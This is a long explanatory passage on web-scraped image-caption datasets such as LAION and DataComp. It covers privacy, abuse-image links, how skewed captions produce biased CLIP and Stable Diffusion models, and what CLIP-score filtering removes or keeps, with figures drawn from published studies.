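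LAION also stresses that it distributes links, not pictures. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. This is partly right, because only the website can delete its file, but LAION can delete its own link and has done so when asked. In 2024 it removed links to children's photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported, including some in which LAION found no private information. Handling cases one at a time is a weak approach because people must first discover that they are in the dataset.

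The privacy audit concludes that European data protection rules cover personal information even on public pages. California law exempts some information that people have made public themselves, but the exemption would not cover a leaked document.

The critics most readily accept the reply that outsiders can audit only open datasets. Birhane and colleagues call access to the data essential for their kind of work and regret that more and more organisations refuse it. Thiel told Hendrix that he could do his analysis only because LAION had been open about its data, and that he suspected other companies' generators had the same problem to varying degrees. Google's developers found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M when they used it for Imagen, but nobody outside Google can examine the rest of Imagen's training data.

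Closed companies sometimes report what they find. According to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, Amazon filed some 380,000 of the reports that American authorities counted under "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025. Every one was a match to a known image, though news stories took the reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Companies would file such reports if they checked collected data against fingerprint lists, as Thiel recommends. Without knowing how many files Amazon checked, though, nobody can calculate a rate to compare with LAION's.

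LAION complained that it learned of Thiel's report from a journalist a day before publication, too late to remove the links first. The withdrawal also made the dataset harder to audit. Salvaggio (2024) noted in *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* that several websites took down their LAION search tools within two weeks, so artists could no longer check whether the data included their work. LAION has since restored access with Re-LAION-5B, but only for people who state their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

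## How skewed captions turn into biased models

Models trained on web captions reproduce many of the stereotypes that auditors find in the captions. This resemblance doesn't show that the captions caused the bias, since both could reflect the same imbalances in society, and developers' choices in building and sampling from a model can also skew its output. Researchers can get better evidence by comparing how often a word occurs with pictures of a particular group with what the model does, or by changing the training data and retraining the model.

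### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Captions often don't mention whether the person in a picture is a man or a woman, so counting men and women requires looking at the pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did this by machine in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using a September 2022 copy of the dataset that still had 90.7% of the pairs. A detection program drew 276,824,258 bounding boxes, rectangles that each enclose one person. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels for people that small didn't reliably agree with human ones. About 200 million boxes remained, in 107.5 million pictures.

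Many boxes show only part of a person or include several people, so the team built its own classifier for them. Three models that answer questions about images labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The team selected 100,000 of these, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and trained the classifier on most of them. On the test boxes, it gave the agreed label 97.2% of the time. This overstates its accuracy, because the selection had removed most of the hard cases. On two other datasets labelled by people, it was right 95% and 90% of the time.

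For race and ethnicity, the team searched the captions for countries and terms connected with seven categories, and again trained a classifier on boxes that all three models put in the same category. The classifier was 87.4% accurate. These labels reflect how a person looks to a model, which may differ from how the person identifies, and the gender labels have no category for non-binary people.

By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. The classifier found no clear sign of race or ethnicity in more than half of the boxes.

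### Which groups appear with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "inmate". They compared each group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole dataset, leaving out pictures with unclear or mixed labels.

| Group | Change in share when the caption has a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
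| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These changes are relative. Middle Eastern people appear in only a small fraction of LAION-400M's pictures, but their share is about three times as large among pictures whose captions contain a crime word.

A caption can contain a crime word without accusing the person in the picture, who could be the victim, a lawyer or an actor who plays a thief. The list also includes "battery", which usually has nothing to do with crime. Such cases add noise, but they would have to be much more common for some groups than for others to produce the differences in the table.

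Negative language follows a similar pattern. The team scored the captions with VADER, a program that rates a text by its positive and negative words. Among the captions that weren't neutral, 33% were negative for pictures of men and 21% for pictures of women. The share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. News photographs of wars probably account for some of this, and their captions may be accurate. But a model that learns about a group mostly from captions about war will still connect that group with war.

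The pictures are also skewed. The team had a model describe each detected person and looked for the topics most closely tied to each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers for white women. The model based its descriptions on the pictures, so this pattern doesn't depend on how site owners worded the alt text.

### One point on the line

Girrbach and colleagues compared bias in the data with bias in the models, using a list of social categories, mostly roles and occupations such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They measured both biases for 2,261 of these categories, each found in at least 100 captions, and plotted one against the other.

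As an invented example, suppose 1,000 captions contain the word "sailor", and each belongs to a picture that shows only men or only women. If 150 of those pictures show women, the dataset bias for "sailor" is 0.15, the share of pictures that show women.

For CLIP, the team measured how much closer the word is to pictures of women than to pictures of men. If $\bar{s}_F$ and $\bar{s}_M$ are the word's average cosine similarities to the two sets of pictures, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its similarities to all of them, the model's bias is

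$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_M}{\sigma}$$

The formula for CLIP's ideal similarity, $\tau \log r$ plus a constant, predicts roughly what $d$ should be. Suppose women are in 45% of pictures that show only one gender. The odds that such a picture shows a woman are then 0.45/0.55 overall and 0.15/0.85 when the caption contains "sailor", so the odds with "sailor" are 0.22 times as high. The logarithm of 0.22 is about −1.5, so at a temperature of 0.01, pictures of women should score about 0.015 lower with "sailor" than pictures of men. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.02, $d$ is about −0.77, and the point for "sailor" is at 0.15 on the horizontal axis and −0.77 on the vertical axis.

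The team then fitted a straight line through all the points. $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.71 when the pictures of men and women came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other collections. Results for 12 CLIP models were similar. The fit was worse on a second word list with more adjectives.

The team gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and collected up to 100 pictures per category that showed exactly one person of clear gender. They measured the model's bias as the share of women in those pictures. $R^2$ was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The paper summarizes all these $R^2$ values as 60% to 70%.

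### What the straight line proves

An $R^2$ of 0.64 means that the data's gender shares predict 64% of the variation in bias across categories, not that captions cause 64% of the bias. In the first version of their abstract, Girrbach and colleagues wrote that co-occurrences "linearly explained" the bias. In a later version, they wrote that a linear fit "predicts" it, which is closer to what they measured.

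The fit would be just as good if Stable Diffusion drew ten percentage points fewer women for every category, since that would shift the line without changing how closely the points follow it. The fit also doesn't show that the bias came from this particular dataset. Stable Diffusion learned from selections of LAION-5B, but the team counted captions in LAION-400M and got about as good a fit as for the CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. Counts from any large web collection might fit nearly as well. The labels could also improve the fit artificially, because one of the models that labelled the training sample also labelled Stable Diffusion's pictures. If it labelled everyone in an apron as a woman, both measurements would shift in the same direction.

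Even so, the data probably cause most of CLIP's bias. A CLIP model starts with random weights, so it must have learned what a sailor looks like from its training pairs, and its bias runs in the direction expected from the training objective. It is still unclear which feature of the pairs matters. Captions with "sailor" may also contain "his" or a man's name, and the model could learn the association from those words. The team leaves such indirect effects for later work.

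The 30% to 40% that the line doesn't explain could still come from the same source. The ideal similarity depends on the logarithm of the odds, which doesn't change linearly with the share of women. If that share falls from 15% to 5%, the predicted score changes three times as much as when it falls from 55% to 45%. Small samples also add scatter. With 100 captions and a true share of one half, the measured share will often be off by five points or more.

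Guidance adds further skew. Without it, a perfect model would draw women in 15% of its pictures of sailors. Each unit of the guidance weight $w$ multiplies the odds of drawing a woman by 0.22, so the share falls to about 4% at $w = 1$ and 0.2% at $w = 3$. The share would stay the same only for a category with exactly the average share of women.

It is hard to measure how much an image generator exaggerates the bias in its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compares the share of women in generated pictures of an occupation with their share in LAION pictures whose captions mention that occupation. It finds that apparent increases in bias often come from a mismatch between the test prompts and the training captions. For example, a prompt may contain little more than the occupation, while real captions add names and places.

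The main alternative explanation for biased models is that society itself is imbalanced, but those imbalances usually reach the model through the data. If most sailors are men, most photographs of sailors will show men. Captions can also depart from reality, because people mention what they find unusual. In *Generative Visual Prompt* (2022), a face generator steered by CLIP produced women 81.6% of the time for "a photo of a person without makeup". Far more men than women go without make-up, so neither society nor the pictures can explain the result. The paper argues that people are more likely to write "without makeup" when the person is a woman.

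### Faces labelled "criminal"

If skewed captions cause bias, a dataset with worse captions should produce a more biased model. LAION-2B-en had a slightly higher rate of hateful captions than LAION-400M, so comparing models trained on the two seemed a reasonable way to test this. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, the 2023 paper that compared the captions, also found that training on LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset, made a model more likely to label Black faces as "criminal".

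In 2024 the same group, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 14 models in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*. They used the Chicago Face Dataset, which has photographs of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. The people had consented and stated their own race and gender. For each photograph, a model chose the best match among eight phrases of the form "a photo of a criminal". The other seven used "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" for men after training on LAION-400M and after training on LAION-2B-en.

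| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

The larger dataset raised the rate in the large model and lowered it in both small ones. In ViT-B-32, it fell by 20 percentage points for Black men and 47 for Latino men. The paper's abstract reports these figures as the result for the smaller models.

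A falling rate doesn't mean that the model became fairer. In ViT-B-32, the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 points to 46 because the rate fell much further for white men. In the large model, "criminal" rose by 65 points for Black men while "suspicious person" fell by about as much, so the larger dataset mostly replaced one accusation with another. "Human being" rose by 50 points for Asian men but by only one point for Black men.

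Small changes in similarity can cause swings this big. The test multiplies each similarity by 100 before converting it into a probability, so a lead of 0.01 makes one phrase 2.7 times as probable as another. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that using other labels, replacing "human being" with a synonym, or choosing a different model could have reversed the result. They also had no control over batch size and other training settings. Still, every model in the table chose "criminal" most often for Black men, whichever dataset it was trained on. Latino men came second in every case except the large model trained on LAION-400M, which chose the label more often for white men than for Latino men.

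### Model size, data size and data source

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) varied model size and training data separately, comparing small and large CLIP models trained on OpenAI's private set of 400 million image-caption pairs, on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B. They tested the models on about 11,000 portraits from FairFace and 4,934 pictures of people in everyday scenes from PATA. Their measure, max skew, is the relative gap in how often a model gives a label to each of two groups. For example, if a model gives a crime label to 12% of Black men and 8% of white men, the skew is 0.5.

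| Model and training data | Gender skew, FairFace | Gender skew, PATA | Race skew, FairFace | Race skew, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenAI's data | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| Large, OpenAI's data | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Small, LAION-400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Small, LAION-2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Large, LAION-400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| Large, LAION-2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

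Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the skew in six of the eight comparisons. Al Sahili and colleagues also tested adjectives for warmth and for competence, and across all three tests the skew rose in 14 of 24 comparisons and fell in 10. They write that every measure got worse with more data, but these results are more mixed.

Using a larger model cut gender skew to about a fifth with OpenAI's data but raised it in three of four comparisons with LAION's. With the same amount of data, models trained on LAION's image-caption pairs showed more gender skew than those trained on OpenAI's in three of four comparisons, and less race skew in three of four. The paper's abstract states the opposite for both, although its results section matches the table on gender. Whichever version is right, the source of the data changes which groups a model treats worse, but this comparison can't isolate the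 cause, because two organisations trained the models and only OpenAI can examine its pairs.

The large LAION-2B model gave a crime label to only 3% of FairFace's portraits, but in the Chicago test a model of the same type, trained on the same data, labeled 77% of Black men as criminals. The rate depends on the photographs and the competing labels, so a single percentage is a poor guide to how a model would behave in use.

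The team also tried three ways to reduce bias without retraining the model. Bias Prompts removes the directions associated with gender and race from the caption vectors. Prompt Array adds a few learned tokens before each caption, chosen so that a second program can't predict a person's group from the similarity scores. SANER adds a small layer to the text encoder that keeps words such as "person" equally close to "man" and "woman".

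All three worked unevenly. On FairFace, Bias Prompts cut the large LAION-400M model's gender skew for crime labels from 2.18 to 0.12 but raised its race skew from 2.76 to 4.31. In OpenAI's small model, it cut the gender skew from 1.19 to 0.11, but did so by raising the share of portraits given a crime label from 8% to 28%. SANER reduced both gender and race skew in the large LAION-2B model by about a quarter, a smaller improvement but one without such a drawback.

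Making image generators larger doesn't seem to fix the problem either. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) analyses about 2.3 million pictures generated from 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and occupations. The generators drew men by default, and the larger ones were not noticeably less biased.

### Sexualised pictures that nobody asked for

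The audits of LAION-400M found pornography linked to ordinary words for women. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether models trained on such data sexualise women and girls even when the prompt doesn't call for it. They gave two image generators prompts that contained only an age and the word "girl" or "boy", then ran a classifier for sexualised content on the pictures. For girls, it flagged up to 42% of pictures from Stable Diffusion and up to 73% from VQGAN-CLIP, an older system that alters a picture until CLIP scores it as a good match for the prompt. For boys, it flagged at most 9%.

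The association between "girl" and sexualised images in VQGAN-CLIP probably came from CLIP, because the system's image generator had learned from ImageNet, a collection organised by object. CLIP itself showed the same tendency with non-sexual photographs of scientists, doctors and executives. In eight of nine CLIP models, photographs of female executives were more closely associated with sexual descriptions, as opposed to descriptions of the job, than photographs of male executives were. The same was true of doctors in seven models and of scientists in three.

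The effect also varies by nationality. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "woman from Colombia", "woman from Venezuela" and "woman from Peru" averaged 0.6 to 0.8 for "sexy", and that its safety filter blocked 17 of the 150 pictures. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), prompts with "asian" or "japanese" mainly produced explicit nudity, but those with "nigerian" produced ordinary pictures. A search for "Nigerian" on LAION-400M's search page also returned pornography, so the top search results are a poor guide to what a generator will draw.

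None of these studies changed the training data, but Stable Diffusion's developers did when they filtered out sexual pictures before training version 2.1. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) finds that version 2.1 produced less explicit material than 1.5 when prompted for it directly, but that prompts naming an artistic style still led it to generate nude women. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the developers had also replaced the text encoder.

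In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of the same generator, each on about 8 million pictures, changing only the share that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, 90% of them written to bring out harmful content.

| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
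| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Nudity and sexual content rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training pictures, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a set of 1 million instead of 8 million raised the unsafe output from 20.6% to 26.2%. The proportion of unsafe pictures therefore mattered more than their number, as the theory of diffusion models predicts. In the dispute over dataset size, this suggests that a bigger dataset makes a generator worse only if its mix of pictures is worse.

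However, the experiment didn't reproduce the unrequested pictures. With the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data contained. This may be because the training pictures came from other image generators, and many had detailed machine-written captions. If a caption says that a picture shows nudity, a model can learn to connect nudity with the words for it. On the web, a pornographic picture may have a caption that says little more than "Latina", and the model then learns to connect nudity with that word. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

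Newer generators may also have improved. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated pictures of women from neutral prompts as significantly less sexual than the other pictures. They rated pictures from prompts with negative descriptions as more sexual, regardless of gender.

The text encoder is another possible source of bias, particularly in Stable Diffusion 1, which uses the encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training their generator with three different encoders, including SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to ignore unsafe concepts.

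| Text encoder | Unsafe output, no unsafe training pictures | Unsafe output, 1.2% unsafe training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The choice of encoder made a larger difference than removing the unsafe pictures did, but the unsafe pictures added between 3 and 4 points with every encoder.

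## Filtering the pairs, and what filters wrongly remove or keep

Developers usually deal with faulty captions by discarding pairs, so that the model learns from fewer, cleaner pairs instead of more, noisier ones. Pareek and colleagues' simplified CLIP, in which the error grows in proportion to $1/(\eta\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ pairs with a matched share of $\eta$, gives a rough idea of when this pays. A filter that keeps a fraction $f$ of the pool and raises the matched share from $\eta$ to $\eta'$ therefore lowers the error if

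$$\eta'\sqrt{f} > \eta$$

With $f = 0.3$ the square root is 0.55, so the matched share has to rise by a factor of more than 1.8. If 40% of a pool's captions match, over 73% would need to match after filtering. If more than 55% match before filtering, even a perfect filter this strict does harm. This may partly explain why filtering LAION's pairs a second time by CLIP score did not help. However, the formula treats all matching pairs as equally useful, and real filters also change the mix of subjects.

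### Competing filters on the same pool

In the DataComp benchmark, by Gadre and colleagues, every participant trains a CLIP model with the same code and the same amount of computation, and chooses only which pairs to train on. The benchmark then evaluates the model, without further training, on 38 tests of classification and retrieval (matching pictures with captions). The pool comes in four sizes, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. Training always runs through as many examples as the full pool contains, so if a filter keeps a quarter of the pool, the model sees each remaining pair four times. The smallest run takes four hours on one graphics processor, and the largest takes 81 hours on 512 of them.

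The team's basic filter keeps pairs with an English caption of more than two words and a picture that is neither tiny nor very elongated. LAION-2B's rule requires an English caption and a CLIP score above 0.28. The combined filter keeps pairs that are in the top 30% by CLIP score and have a picture resembling those in ImageNet. The team judged resemblance by sorting the pictures into 100,000 groups and keeping the groups closest to ImageNet's training pictures. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for each pool size.

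| Filter | Share kept | 12.8 million | 128 million | 1.28 billion | 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 72.3% |
| Basic | 23% | 3.8% | 22.6% | 51.6% | not reported |
| LAION-2B's rule | 10% | 3.1% | 23.0% | 55.3% | 75.5% |
| CLIP score | 30% | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% | 76.4% |
| Combined | 11% | 3.9% | 29.7% | 63.1% | 79.2% |

Every filter improved accuracy at every pool size, although the advantage of CLIP filtering shrank from 9.7 points at 128 million pairs to 4.1 points at 12.8 billion. In the pool of 1.28 billion pairs, training on a random tenth lowered accuracy from 45.9% to 42.6%, while training on the tenth with the highest CLIP scores raised it to 52.8%.

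The best cut-off hardly moved with scale, because in DataComp the length of training grows with the pool, so the model being trained sees each pair in the top 30% about 3.3 times at every size. When the larger of OpenAI's two CLIP models did the scoring, keeping the top 30% gave the best ImageNet result in the three smaller pools. In the largest pool the top 25% was slightly ahead, at 76.8% against 76.4%, but the top 30% had the better average over all 38 tests. The loss in accuracy from filtering too strictly did change with scale. Keeping only the top 10% cut accuracy by more than half in the smallest pool, by 7.5 points at 128 million pairs and by 5 points at 1.28 billion.

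Outside the benchmark, a developer may train for much longer on the same pool. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) argues that the cut-off should depend on the planned amount of computation, and criticises earlier filters for ignoring it. The model may see each of the best pairs only a few times in a short run, but in a long run it sees them so often that it can learn more from new pairs of lower quality.

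The combined filter leads partly because it selects pictures that resemble ImageNet's, and ImageNet is the main benchmark. On the largest pool, it beat CLIP filtering by 2.8 points on ImageNet but by only 1.3 points on the average of all the tests. On retrieval, LAION-2B's filtering rule did best, scoring 62.0% to the combined filter's 60.8%.

Even so, the improvement is large. The team released the 1.4 billion pairs that the combined filter kept from the full pool as DataComp-1B. A CLIP model trained on this set scores 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points higher than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation.

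### Why a better classifier can be a worse filter

*Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) used a range of CLIP models to filter the pool of 128 million pairs, then trained a new model on each selection. A filter's own accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One filter worked about as well as OpenAI's 2021 model, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 30% lower.

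A filter's usefulness depended on the quality of the data it was trained on. The team trained filters on 10 million pairs from CC-12M, a fairly clean collection, and replaced more and more of these with raw pairs from Common Crawl. The filters' own ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but once even a small portion of the data was raw, the pairs they selected were only slightly better than the unfiltered pool.

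This is probably because classifying and filtering require different comparisons. To classify a picture, a model only has to rank the right name above the other names for that picture. A filter has to compare scores across different pictures and give low scores to bad pairs. A model trained on raw web captions has learned that file names go with snapshots and shop names go with products, so it can give such pairs high scores and still tell a goldfish from a shark.

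For their best filter, Fang and colleagues further trained OpenAI's CLIP on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then on ImageNet and two sets of captioned photographs, one of them COCO. They kept the highest-scoring 15% of CommonPool and called this dataset DFN-2B. The table compares models of the same design, each trained on 12.8 billion examples.

| Training set | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
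|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 73.1% | 60.1% |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 75.5% | 61.7% |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| DFN-2B | 81.4% | 66.9% |

The clean pairs were more useful for building the filter than as training data. Adding them to DFN-2B left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.3%. Building the filter took less than a fiftieth of the computation used to train the CLIP models. The team's image encoder also did better on a task outside the 38 tests. A language model connected to it correctly answered 48.3% of a standard set of questions about pictures, compared with 45.5% when connected to OpenAI's encoder.

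### The benchmark in 2025 and 2026

A CLIP score measures how well a caption fits its picture, which is only a stand-in for how much a model would learn from the pair. Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, trained a scoring model to estimate the usefulness directly. The scoring model, with parameters $\phi$, gives each pair in a batch a weight $w$. A CLIP model with parameters $\theta$ takes one training step on the weighted batch, and the program then measures its loss on labelled pictures, such as ImageNet's training set. In the simplest form the two steps are

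$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{web}}(\theta, w), \qquad \phi' = \phi - \mu\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{labelled}}(\theta')$$

where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the step sizes. Because $\theta'$ depends on the weights, the second gradient shows how each weight affected the result on the labelled pictures. If more weight on a pair would have helped, the scoring model learns to score pairs like it higher.

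On its own this did no better than DataComp's combined filter. The gains came from using the same procedure to mix 12 existing scores, and from a new way of sampling. Most filters keep the top 15% to 20% of pairs and repeat them all equally often. Shechter and Carmon draw pairs at random, weighted by score, and lower a pair's score each time they draw it, so the best pairs appear up to 56 times. These results are for the pool of 128 million pairs.

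| Filter | ImageNet | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp's best combined filter | 30.5% | 32.8% |
| Fang and colleagues' filter | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, joined with two other filters | 38.1% | 37.8% |
| Learned scoring model alone | 31.6% | 32.3% |
| Mixture of 12 scores | 35.9% | 37.1% |
| Mixture of 12 scores, new sampling | 40.1% | 37.5% |

The 40.1% was 1.9 points above the best entry on the DataComp leaderboard. However, the new sampling added 4.2 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 to the average, and it lowered retrieval from 31.0% to 29.2%. A method that learns from ImageNet's training pictures should improve most on ImageNet.

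Simpler filters remain hard to beat at small scale. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tried selecting pairs by a different quantity calculated from CLIP's vectors and found that the plain CLIP score "remains a very strong baseline". *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) still treats Fang and colleagues' filter as the strongest rival on the pool of 128 million pairs. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) gave the task to an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7. The agent writes a filter, receives the DataComp score of a model trained on its selection, and revises the filter, with each round taking about four hours. This feedback can tune a filter to the benchmark's tests, a risk that Gadre and colleagues foresaw when they held back three secret test sets.

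CommonPool is also shrinking, because it consists of links that can stop working. Shechter and Carmon could download only 119 million of the 128 million pairs. When they retested older filters on those pairs, accuracy was 0.1 to 1 point lower than the published figures. For the pool of 12.8 million, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports obtaining 11.49 million pairs, while the agent study recovered only 8.77 million. Scores from different years therefore come from different data, and a half-point gap between two papers means little unless one team has trained both models on the same surviving pairs.

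Companies still use such filters. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, keeps web pairs with high CLIP scores and uses other models to write new captions for many of the rest, according to its *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) lists checks for badly mismatched captions, corrupted images and unsafe content in the data for an image generator.

### Comparing CommonPool before and after filtering

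These accuracy figures don't show which pairs a filter removes. Hong and colleagues examined this by applying the standard CLIP filter to the 12.8-million-pair edition of CommonPool, which left 3.84 million pairs. They then calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that survived. The overall pass rate is 30% by design, so a group with a lower rate makes up a smaller share of the dataset after filtering.

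CommonPool doesn't record who is in its pictures or where they come from, so the team had to infer both. They searched captions for identity words, ran a language detector on 100,000 captions, and estimated the country from web domains and server addresses. They also ran Amazon's Rekognition on 100,000 pictures and studied the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face.

Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed filtering much less often than those with other identity words. Captions containing "technology" or "career" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned men, while those containing "queen" or "valentines" were more likely to pass if they also mentioned women.

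English captions made up 35.5% of the sample, and 48% of them passed the CLIP filter. If 30% of the whole sample passed, only about 20% of captions in other languages did, and English captions made up about 57% of all the captions that passed. OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English text, so it often gives low scores to accurate captions in other languages. Captions in Spanish, Dutch, French and German passed more often than those in most non-Western languages, perhaps because these languages resemble English.

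Websites from Western countries also had higher pass rates than others. Language seems to explain much of this, since the gap was smaller among English captions alone, where some non-Western countries had high rates.

### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues call it exclusion amplification when a group already under-represented in the pool also passes the filter at a lower rate, which widens the gap. Their figures for faces are an example. To check Rekognition, they labelled each face by comparing its CLIP vector with those of photographs in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own gender.

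| | Labelled male | Labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 3,070 | 2,444 |
| Pictures after filtering | 847 | 608 |
| Pass rate | 27.6% | 24.9% |

There were 26% more male pictures than female ones before filtering and 39% more afterwards. Filtering multiplies the ratio of male to female pictures by the ratio of their pass rates, so the new ratio is $1.256 \times 27.6/24.9 = 1.39$. With Rekognition's labels, male pictures outnumbered female ones by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards. The difference in pass rates in the table is only just larger than chance would produce in a sample of this size, but the larger Rekognition sample shows the same pattern.

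Below the age of 20, female faces were both more common and more likely to pass than male faces. Above 20 the reverse was true, so older women and younger men lost the most. For race, the most common group was not the most likely to pass. About two-thirds of the faces were labelled White, but they passed less often than Latino and Black faces, and only Asian faces had a lower rate. The race labels are less reliable, since the method correctly identified only 65% of Latina women in a test.

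A lower pass rate doesn't prove that the filter is unfair to a group. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless alt text, and the filter would then be correctly dropping bad captions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. To do so, someone would have to read a sample of the discarded pairs from each group and count the accurate captions.

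The likely effect also depends on the type of model. A recognition model's accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of good examples, and on that scale the difference between 24.9% and 27.6% is less than a twentieth of a tenfold increase. If a tenfold increase adds 10 points of accuracy, as in the earlier invented example, the loss for women's faces is under half a point. An image generator reproduces the proportions in its training data, where the female share of these pictures drops from 44.3% to 41.8%. The difference between English and other languages is far larger and would matter to both types.

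### What the filter lets through

Stock-photo websites had the highest pass rate of any category in the audit, 20 percentage points above the next. Their captions tend to be exact, as Getty's are, so CLIP gives them high scores. Their high pass rate raises the share of watermarked pictures in the filtered data, which is one reason generators need separate watermark filters. Hong and colleagues found both watermarked pictures and small previews without watermarks from these sites.

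Popular American and British news sites, including that of The New York Times, also passed the filter at well above the average rate, although news and media sites as a whole did not. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, had a high rate too. The audit highlights the legal implications, because many of the pairs the filter rates highest come from businesses that make their money by selling the pictures or text.

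CommonPool's makers had run safety filters on both text and pictures before anyone applied the CLIP filter. To see what the safety filters had missed, the team looked up the websites behind about 400,000 pairs. A commercial service classified the sites behind 4,104 of the pairs as having adult or violent content. The team read the captions of those pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit.

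CLIP filtering removes most explicit captions, though nobody designed it to do so. It kept 11 of the 211, or 5%, compared with 30% of pairs overall. Hong and colleagues estimate that CommonPool has 6.3 to 7.2 million explicit captions and that 250,000 to 450,000 remain after CLIP filtering. The second range should be wider, about 180,000 to 630,000, because it rests on only 11 captions. Both estimates are too low in one respect, since the team read only English captions from sites that the service had flagged and did not check the pictures.

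### Removing sexual pictures and losing women

Filters for unsafe content can also change who appears in the data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI prepared hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to train its image generator. The company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures and set them to miss as few as possible, because a developer can add data later but can hardly make a model forget. The classifiers removed about 5% of the pictures, and most of those removed broke no rule.

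To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version drew fewer explicit images, but it also showed a stronger gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. The likely cause is that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that women appeared more often in sexualised pictures in the original data, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

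The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, with equal numbers from each. The weight is

$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} = \frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}$$

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a picture comes from the unfiltered set, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the filtered distribution by this ratio for each picture recovers the unfiltered distribution.

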